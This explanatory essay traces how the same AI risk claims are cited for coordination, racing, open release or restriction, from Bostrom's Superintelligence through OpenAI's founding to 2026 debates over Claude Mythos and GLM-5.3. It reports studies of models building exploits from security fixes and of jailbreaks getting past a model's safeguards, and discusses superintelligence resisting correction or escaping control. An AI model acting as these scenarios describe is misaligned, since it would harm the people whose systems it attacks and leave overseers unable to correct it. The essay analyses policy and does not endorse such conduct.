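# How the same AI risk argument is used for opposite policies

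## What does it mean for a risk argument to be redirected?

A risk argument about artificial intelligence (AI) combines a claim that some AI system or development could cause serious harm with a recommendation for what a company or government should do about it. People can easily keep the claim and change the recommendation. Since 2014, researchers, executives and politicians have cited much the same dangers to call for international agreements, a race against rival countries, publishing AI models, and keeping them from most people.

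A common claim in 2026 was that AI may soon find and exploit software flaws (that is, build working attacks on them) faster than people can fix them. Much of the support for it came in April from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported that the AI company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By July, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Microsoft was issuing more than 600 fixes in a month, a record, and security researchers worried that attackers would soon exploit flaws faster than organisations could install the fixes.

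In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry tested a version of the claim in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and gave it the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It did this for all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, in under two days and for about $1,000 of computing per version. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed. So the "may soon" in the claim is already out of date for at least one widely used program.

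Four people could accept all of this and still favor different policies. Each argument below starts from the claim about software flaws, and the italics mark the belief each person adds.

- For coordination: *every country depends on the same software, and rivals will hold back their own models if they can check that others do too.* So governments and companies should agree to limit or slow such models.
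- For racing: *a rival will build such models whatever anyone else does, and the country with the better model can repair its systems first.* So the country should stay ahead.
- For open release: *attackers will get strong models in any case, and most defenders will have equally strong ones only if anyone can download them.* So developers should publish their models.
- For restriction: *attackers do not have such models yet, and a delay gives chosen defenders time to make repairs.* So developers or governments should limit who can use them.

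The sentence about software flaws is a risk claim, a statement that some AI system or development could cause serious harm, with no policy attached. Each sentence in italics is a bridging premise, the further belief, often unstated, that leads from a risk claim to a policy. A risk claim is redirected when someone uses it to support a policy that its author opposes or did not propose.

### Why a statement of danger implies no policy

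A risk claim describes what may happen. To choose a policy, a person must also believe something about how each option would affect the danger, how rivals and attackers would respond, and what drawbacks it would have. The claim about software flaws only compares the speed of attacks with the speed of repairs. A government worried that attacks will outpace repairs could slow the attackers, speed up the repairs, or give the fast tool to one side first.

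Ament and colleagues themselves advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them sooner. This is a fifth policy drawn from the same claim, and it is compatible with the other four. The researchers also declined to say how downloadable models will affect the offence-defence balance, meaning whether wider access to a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Advocates of open release and advocates of restriction both need that answer, and the experiment does not provide it.

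*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI risks at length but makes no specific policy recommendations. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. How readers resolve this dilemma depends on beliefs they already hold.

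Even a stated goal may not determine which policy to support. Supporters of racing often want to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that others could no longer resist the leader. Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people), accepts this goal but replies that it supports cooperation equally well, since an agreement could also stop a rival from gaining such a lead. This reply again depends on a bridging premise, that states would keep the agreement and could verify compliance.

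### The four policies in use

Coordination is the policy of limiting or pacing AI by agreement between companies or states. In *The global AI threat has arrived*, Zhang (2026) argues for it on the grounds that the spread of skills like those of Mythos helps attackers, because people and organisations are slow to defend themselves. The threat is global, so Zhang concludes that the United States, China and others should manage it through diplomacy. China Books Review's *Before parity* makes a more concrete proposal. When a new model crosses a defined capability threshold, its makers would pause so that defenders could catch up, and Beijing would promise the same restraint for when a Chinese model takes the lead. In a letter of 14 May, Senator Banks also cited Mythos as grounds for urgency, but called hopes of a "grand bargain" with China naive and recommended talks on a narrower set of issues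 (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

Some advocates of coordination ask for much more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several calls for international restrictions on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work) or for a worldwide halt to developing frontier models (the most capable models of their time). Such calls usually come from a fear of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

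Racing is the policy of building powerful AI before a rival does. In spring 2026, a former official of the US National Security Council wrote in the Financial Times article *China's own Mythos is coming* that American security against cyberattack depends on the largest possible lead over China. The writer put that lead at about seven months and thought that tighter export controls could stretch it to 18 or more. Export controls are laws that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The writer wanted them to cover AI chips, the machines that make chips, and access to American models, partly because Chinese companies use those models for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Under this argument, banks, hospitals and power companies should use the extra months to repair their software, because the lead won't protect it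 otherwise.

Open release is the policy of publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) explicitly states the bridging premise that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable strength. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August. The letter concedes that developers cannot take back published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds a practical reason for open release: a closed model's safeguards can block a defender who asks it to find and repair holes in someone else's software, because the request resembles an attacker's.

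Restriction is the policy of limiting who may build, obtain or use a model, by law or by company decision. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, giving it to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and announcing no general release. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reasoned that similar skills would soon spread to other models and that trusted defenders needed a head start. The paper credits those defenders with finding more than 10,000 flaws. The head start was short, because the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates the usual delay at six to seven months. A delay of about half a year helps an organisation a lot only if it can repair its systems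 in that time.

### How the policies combine

The same organisation can hold more than one of these four positions. Anthropic's April announcement combines two of them, since the company both withheld the model and wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Eight of the eleven outside partners that Anthropic named at the launch of its restricted programme, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, later signed the open letter in favour of open weights. A company can consistently think that one unusually dangerous model should reach defenders first and that governments should leave open models in general alone.

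States also mix policies, and can race abroad while restricting at home. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a few weeks in which the US president signed an order asking developers to let government agencies test models for 30 days before release, and agreed with China to reopen talks on AI safety that had lapsed in 2024. The two countries kept competing, with restriction as one of the means. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that by July Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, and Beijing was considering export limits on its own AI technology, including open-weight models.

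The same person can also support racing in some areas of AI and coordination in others. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Beall (2025) wanted America to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but held that nobody can win a race to superintelligence and that a narrow deal on it might be possible if each side could verify the other's conduct. Finding out whether a risk argument has been redirected therefore requires comparing particular policies, not the general reputations of their supporters.

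### Telling redirection from what resembles it

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *New AI Model Shows How a Data Center Moratorium Puts Every American* uses the danger of Mythos to argue against a proposed halt to building data centres. The advocacy group reasoned that Chinese models could still attack American systems even if America shut down every data centre it has. This is a mild case of redirection. Anthropic's announcement didn't mention data-centre construction, so the group used Anthropic's warning to support a policy Anthropic had not proposed. But Anthropic had itself asked for an American lead, and the premise connecting the warning to the group's policy is close to Anthropic's own.

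Redirecting an argument differs from misquoting it, which means getting the author's words or position wrong. A critic who wrote that Anthropic wants to outlaw open-weight models would be misquoting the company. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, records its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", alongside its call for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Readers can catch a misquotation by checking the original text, but they can't rule out redirection that way, because a person who redirects a warning may report it with perfect accuracy.

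Honest disagreement about premises is harder to separate from redirection, because the two often occur in the same text. Two people disagree in this sense when they share a risk claim but dispute the step from it to a policy. Dung does this when he questions whether the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage. He disputes the racers' reasoning and does not need their warnings to support his own. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) does both. It redirects Anthropic's warning by using the danger as a reason for openness and sturdier systems. It also describes Anthropic's policy, grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, and argues that the benefit will not last because open models trail by only six to nine months, on one researcher's estimate. A text disagrees openly when it describes the original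 policy and gives a reason for rejecting it. If it instead presents the new policy as the only one that could follow from the warning, it omits the premise that connects them, and the reader has to supply it.

Authors also change their own positions, so it matters when they stated them. In April, Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. In June it released a public model built on the same base with added safeguards, and in October it opened its strongest cyber capabilities to qualifying security professionals through three tiers of access. Someone who cites the April decision in December as Anthropic's current view is out of date but has not redirected the argument. The later releases were not quite a reversal, because Anthropic had already said in April that its eventual goal was wide deployment with safeguards.

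None of these distinctions depends on motive. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" but still opposed heavy regulation, arguing that it could make America lose the competition with China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. His argument has the same structure whether or not he is sincere, and any weak point is in the premise about China.

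Redirecting an argument may also be correct. The person who discovers a danger is an authority on that danger, but perhaps not on how Beijing would treat an agreement or how quickly hospitals install updates. A premise can also become outdated. In April 2026 the case for restriction rested on the belief that attackers had nothing like Mythos. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had reported that a model with strong skills of the same kind was free to download, that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, and that defenders could benefit from it too. Someone who then used Anthropic's April warning to argue for faster repairs, or for giving more defenders strong models, would have had better information than Anthropic had in April.

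## How did warnings from 2014 to 2023 come to serve opposite policies?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the first AI warning to reach a wide public, and it included advice. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue a badly chosen goal, resist correction and gain a lead that nobody could reverse. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called the book dense but noted that it had become a best-seller. It said the book's main claim was that AI posed a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons.

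In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mostly recommended coordination. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 reading-group guide to the book, he expected teams close to building superintelligence to cut back on safety to win. He wanted them to collaborate so that progress would slow and more people would share the results. He considered an international project almost sealed off from the outside world, and as a first step proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Goertzel (2015), in an essay also titled *Superintelligence*, took Bostrom to favor heavy regulation and perhaps a limit on who could do advanced research.

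### The founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Early in 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, praised it in two blog posts. Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He asked governments to regulate it by monitoring progress, requiring safeguards past a certain checkpoint and funding safety research. At this point his policy was close to Bostrom's.

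On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". This is an argument for racing, with a company rather than a country as the rival. It adds to the warning the premises that someone will build the technology whatever anyone does, and that it matters a great deal who builds it first. A month later Altman added that the safest future was a "distributed" one, in which AI empowers individuals. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman still wanted regulation, and planned to release a letter about it once the project was under way.

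In public, the founders stressed distribution. When OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit that December, it wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and, in the version now on its website, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the press release the same day with the ending "as is possible safely", an earlier wording that leaves room to withhold something dangerous.

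The journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether a Dr. Evil could use OpenAI's work too. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the few who are not, and that many AIs would likewise restrain the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI far more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. His argument works only if AIs do what their users want and no one system pulls far ahead of the rest.

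Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attacked both assumptions within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which quotes the interview at length. He replaced Dr. Evil with a Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but does not bother with safety. He argued that if a careful researcher publishes each discovery while still testing it, Dr. Amoral can use that work to finish first. Alexander also worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from weak to superhuman within weeks, leaving no period when everyone has a comparable system. He granted that openness makes sense if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, but he disagreed with OpenAI about which scenario people should prepare for.

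On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court record sent Musk this essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied in under an hour. Without disputing the scenario, Sutskever wrote that the company should "start being less open" as AI came nearer. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he said, and OpenAI need not share the science. He thought sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to the email, which OpenAI later published in answer to him.

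So within a month of the launch, OpenAI's leaders regarded open release as temporary. They partly disclosed this on an early page of the company's website, which said that it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". But anyone who had heard only Altman's reply to Levy would have thought that wide access was itself the protection. In that case, access would matter most when AI became powerful, which is when Sutskever expected to reduce it.

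### Bostrom's reply on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom quoted Musk's argument that spreading AI makes it safer, and accepted part of it. He divided the long-term danger into the control problem of making an AI do what its designers intend and the political problem of getting the people who command it to serve the common good. Openness affects both. He agreed with Musk that if everyone has the same algorithms, a small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits.

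But the race also becomes closer. Bostrom gave the example of a lab that finishes a system and then needs six more months to design and test its controls. If many rivals have nearly the same technology, the lab loses its lead by waiting, and with enough rivals at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, though a lab with a long lead could accept the slower system for a while.

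Bostrom called the idea that many AIs would hold each other in check "quite problematic". He observed that the existence of many competing humans did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Open development might also lead labs to build on the same code, so their systems would share the same flaw. It was unclear whether openness would leave power with ordinary people. If computing power is the bottleneck, influence goes to people who are already rich or in government. If the bottleneck is one last insight, a small team could combine it with the openly shared ideas and win.

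Bostrom also found benefits. Outside researchers could spot dangers that a lab's own staff had convinced themselves did not exist. Rivals who expected to share in the benefits would have less reason to rush. Faster progress would also help people alive today, some of whom will otherwise die before the benefits arrive, though this matters less to someone who gives future generations equal weight. He thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good, but judged that a closer race would increase the risk of extinction overall.

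The paper also applies to Sutskever's plan. Bostrom agreed that a project might publish early, when doing so has little downside, and close later, but he pointed out that openness which a lab can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". OpenAI therefore could not keep the option to close and also use its openness to reassure others that it would never monopolise AI.

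Bostrom partly disagreed with OpenAI's position, but it had some support among people worried about AI. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that the AI safety community was divided over openness and that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

### How much the warnings caused

Musk's concern predated the book. Around 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told him that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, and Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work, according to an excerpt in TIME from Walter Isaacson's biography. Google then bought the company. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on more than 80 interviews, gives Musk's anger at losing DeepMind as one reason for founding OpenAI.

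Musk himself gave a different origin for OpenAI when he testified in April 2026. He traced it to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). Metz and colleagues place this quarrel at a party in July 2015. If they are right, the quarrel cannot have started the project, because Altman had proposed it that May and Musk had agreed to the outline in June. Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, which would fit Musk's account better. Musk was also testifying as the plaintiff in a suit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. The jury rejected his claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict does not settle what the founders believed.

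The emails suggest that warnings about superintelligence persuaded rich and capable people that AI mattered more than almost anything else, and that Google's ownership of DeepMind then gave them a rival. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. Without the warnings, OpenAI might still have existed as an ordinary competitor to Google, but probably not as a non-profit with Musk's backing.

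The founders later used the same fear as an argument against each other. By OpenAI's account, they had concluded by early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars, and Musk sought control of the organisation that would raise the money. That September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reminded him by email that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk left in early 2018, and OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft the following year.

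### Anthropic, and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

Dario Amodei read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts and later led OpenAI's work on large language models. In 2021 he and about 15 colleagues founded Anthropic. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei disliked the commercial direction of the Microsoft deal and that, before leaving, he and others asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal. He said that people with a different vision of how to build AI safely are better off pursuing it themselves than arguing with someone else's vision.

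In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, Anthropic explained why its concern about AI risk led it to build advanced models. It argued that some of the worst problems might appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. The company acknowledged that this research could speed up the technology it feared. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held off releasing it until the gap with other public models had narrowed. The delay is some evidence that the worry affected its decisions, though the eventual release also shows how rivals' progress can limit how long a cautious company waits.

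Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for longer than any of these founders. TIME describes him as a founder of the field of AI alignment who has said for more than two decades that powerful AI could, and likely will, kill everyone. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

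Yudkowsky's role in DeepMind's funding is well documented. Metz and colleagues report that he introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm put £1.4 million into DeepMind in its first major investment. Whether someone else would have funded DeepMind a year later is unknown, and the claim "more than anyone else" is hard to believe when engineers at several companies were building the models. Altman also had an interest in presenting his company as continuing the work of its fiercest critic. Yudkowsky certainly did not accept the premise that people worried about AI should build it themselves. He wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

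### A letter with a policy and a sentence without one

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter also asked for new regulators, liability for harm, and tracking of large pools of computing power. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

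The letter drew on warnings from people who disagreed with it. OpenAI had written in February that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they grew. The letter quoted this and said the point was now, a premise about timing that OpenAI did not share. To support its claim that AI posed profound risks, the letter also cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of language models. Its authors objected within days. They were concerned about exploited workers, biased systems and concentrated power, and thought that talk of "digital minds" drew attention away from the companies responsible. They wanted rules that enforced transparency.

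Yudkowsky accepted the danger but refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said states would have to be ready to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. No major lab announced a pause. In April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

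Musk's position changed quickly. He had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and he presented it in July. According to Fortune (2023), he said that AGI seemed likely to happen, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and a spectator could do little to influence the outcome. He also did not want one company to dominate AI. GZERO Media observed that Musk had "long played it both ways". Perhaps he had, but his reasoning is the same as in Altman's email of May 2015, with OpenAI instead of Google as the company to counter. A person can sincerely ask everyone to stop and then join in because they expect the others to refuse, but each new participant makes that refusal more likely.

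On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. Because the statement left them out, people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it, including executives who had ignored the request for a pause two months before.

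Anyone who uses the pause letter's warnings to argue for faster development visibly contradicts its text. Readers can't check uses of the statement this way, because it calls for the risk to be given priority, and supporters of almost any policy can claim to do that. The useful test is therefore which signatories agreed with a given use.

### Who cited the danger, and for what

The statement cannot have prompted two of the best-known proposals of that spring, because they came before it. On 16 May Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the sentence from Altman's 2015 blog post about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Blumenthal misread the claim itself, because the post was about extinction.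 He and Senator Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework that September.

On 22 May Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would audit any project above a set level of capability or computing power and could restrict what developers deployed, while weaker models would need no licence. They added two premises to the risk argument, that inspectors can measure such a threshold and that stopping the technology altogether is unrealistic because that would require something like global surveillance. Altman and Sutskever soon signed the statement. Bengio also supported tighter control of access to powerful systems, so the proposal was close to what several signatories wanted. Those who had asked for a pause rejected the second premise, at least for the near term.

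Political leaders quoted the sentence word for word. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did so in September while proposing a global panel of experts on AI. In the same speech she offered European AI startups access to public supercomputers for training their models. In October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it too, then said that Britain would not rush to regulate, arguing that a government cannot write sensible laws for something it does not yet understand. He instead announced an institute to test models. Hardly any signatory would have opposed testing, but many also wanted binding rules.

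Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park produced a declaration on 1 November from the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but did not mention extinction. They promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which might differ with national circumstances, but the declaration did not bind anyone to slow down. The premise was that countries should share evidence before agreeing on limits. The warnings probably did have an effect here. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in late May, discussed existential threats with them, and announced the summit two weeks later. The international report on AI safety that Bengio chairs began at the summit.

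Marc Andreessen drew the opposite conclusion from the talk of danger in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his investment firm, a16z, published a week after the statement. He dismissed the fear that AI would decide to kill people as a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and has no wants. The greatest risk, he wrote, was that China would win global AI dominance and the West would not. He wanted American companies to build as fast as they could and open models to spread freely. He rejected the extinction claim but treated Chinese dominance as a danger of similar urgency and scale. He also added the premise that a Chinese lead would be worse than anything a race might bring. Signatories who feared loss of control had no reason to agree, since they believed a machine that nobody controls would be dangerous whichever country built it.

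In February, in a passage that Fortune quoted, Altman had warned that two things could cause "grievous harm to the world": a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's, and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. The first danger supports slowing down and the second supports staying ahead, which made Altman an awkward case for both camps. Within two years, the second had become a standard argument in Washington for racing China.

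Andreessen also accused AI executives of being "bootleggers", who ask for regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Later evidence gives his suspicion some support. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison quotes from the trial record, Altman wrote that one advantage of an OpenAI move was that "it makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email shows a commercial motive seven months before he asked the Senate for licences, but not that this motive led him to ask. He had also asked for regulation in early 2015, before he had a company to protect.

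Supporters of open release replied just before the Bletchley summit with the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla hosted. More than 70 people signed it at first, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They borrowed the earlier statement's language and called openness, transparency and broad access a "global priority". They conceded that people could abuse open models, but argued that the same was true of closed ones, that public scrutiny makes technology safer, and that rushed regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

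This is close to the argument Altman gave Levy in 2015, which relied on restraint by many AIs, but it adds scrutiny by many people. Scrutiny helps most when someone can fix the flaws found, which is possible with ordinary software but not with weights that people have already downloaded. The best-known signatories of the extinction statement did not accept the premise for the strongest systems. A week before the Mozilla letter, Bengio, Hinton and more than 20 colleagues had asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, to pause it if necessary, and to require controls on who could use them.

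## How did the danger of superintelligence become a reason to race China?

The two dangers that Altman named in February 2023, a misaligned superintelligence and an autocracy far ahead in building one, seem to call for opposite policies. Advocates of racing argue that a long lead over China protects against both, because a country can stop to make its systems safe if it is far ahead but not if the race is close. They therefore treat the fear of losing control, which the pause letter gave as a reason to stop, as a reason to get further ahead.

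To see the danger of superintelligence as a reason to race China, a person also has to believe that superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other state, that China will build it even if others hold back, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use it worse, or build it less carefully, than a democracy would. They also have to believe that the leading country will use its lead to work on safety, and that no agreement could provide the same time with less risk.

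### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, made the best-known version of the argument. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that predicted AGI as soon as 2027. According to Lawfare, he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Most of his case about China is in one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*.

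Aschenbrenner begins the chapter with military power. He argues that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists, each better than the best human, and might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted 100 hours, and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks while the coalition lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because the leading country might be able to find and destroy even a rival's nuclear submarines. If AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

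He then argued that China could compete, though he conceded that its best models in 2024 only matched the second tier of American ones. Its factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of a few years earlier, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought American labs were trivially easy to infiltrate, so China could steal their algorithms. He therefore called most urgently for much tighter security at the labs, which many people who oppose racing also want.

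Aschenbrenner cites the Party's mass surveillance, its detention of a million Uyghurs and its treatment of Hong Kong as evidence of how it would use such power. Earlier dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. He argues that a ruler with a robotic police force, which would always obey, might never lose power. He admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly, but he doesn't want the survival of democracy to depend on that.

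Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead over China rests partly on the risk of losing control of AI. He expected that making superhuman systems trustworthy would be very difficult, and thought developers might need to delay by six months at a critical moment or move much of their computing power to safety research. He argued that they could do both with a two-year lead, but that with a two-month lead, fear of China catching up would keep them from doing either.

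Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful." He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each still kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain that lead by secretly breaking a treaty. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

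So he does want coordination, but after the race and on the winner's terms. A government that shares his belief in a decisive advantage has the most reason to attack American data centres just when he wants it to negotiate, and he expected "tremendous" incentives for a first strike. He treats the offer as China's only option, but China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could break it without consequence, and that promise becomes less credible as the country's advantage grows.

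### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related proposal in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He recommended an "entente strategy", a term from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually its opponents would be better off giving up the competition. Amodei justified the strategy with the threat of AI-powered authoritarianism, which he called "too terrible to contemplate". He did not mention loss of control in that passage.

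Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, gives that second danger a much larger place. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country around 2027. They might have hostile goals of their own, terrorists might misuse them, or a government might use them to seize power. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who could seize power, followed by democracies that lead in AI. He also includes AI companies, which he admits is awkward for someone who runs one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

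Amodei says his two main fears conflict, because taking time to build AI safely is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead. His solution is to slow China down. If democracies refuse to sell it chips and chip-making equipment, he argues, they gain a few years to build powerful AI more carefully. He rejects a general halt because other companies would continue if one stopped, and authoritarian states would continue even if every democracy stopped. He sees no way to enforce an agreement with those states, except possibly on bioweapons, which dictators don't want terrorists to have either.

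This version is easier to defend than a plain call for speed. Export controls can lengthen a lead without requiring anyone in America to neglect safety, and Amodei combines them with safety laws at home and a ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance. But he still wants democracies to move "fast enough to comfortably beat the autocracies", and he describes the result as only "a slight moderation" in the pace of AI. Whether that is enough depends on how likely loss of control is. Amodei calls it a real risk but denies that it is inevitable, or that theory alone shows it to be probable. A few extra years would not reassure someone who considers it likely, because an uncontrolled American system would be as deadly as a Chinese one.

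The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the institute that published the pause letter, objected to the strategy soon after the first essay. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argued that the strategy harms American security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and reported that some supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He and Amodei agree that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but disagree about whether the winner of the race could control it.

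### A Manhattan Project or mutual sabotage

By late 2024 the idea had reached the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the necessary equipment its top priority rating, so that suppliers would fill those orders first. All 12 members voted for the report.

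The recommendation contains no measure for keeping AGI under control once it is built. It also makes no case that China is racing to build AGI too. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to the head of the military software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The Commission's long report describes China's wish to lead the AI industry, which is a much more ordinary ambition. Aschenbrenner had at least argued for each step, and had predicted a Chinese effort "if and when" the Party took AGI seriously, whereas Helberg spoke of that effort as already happening.

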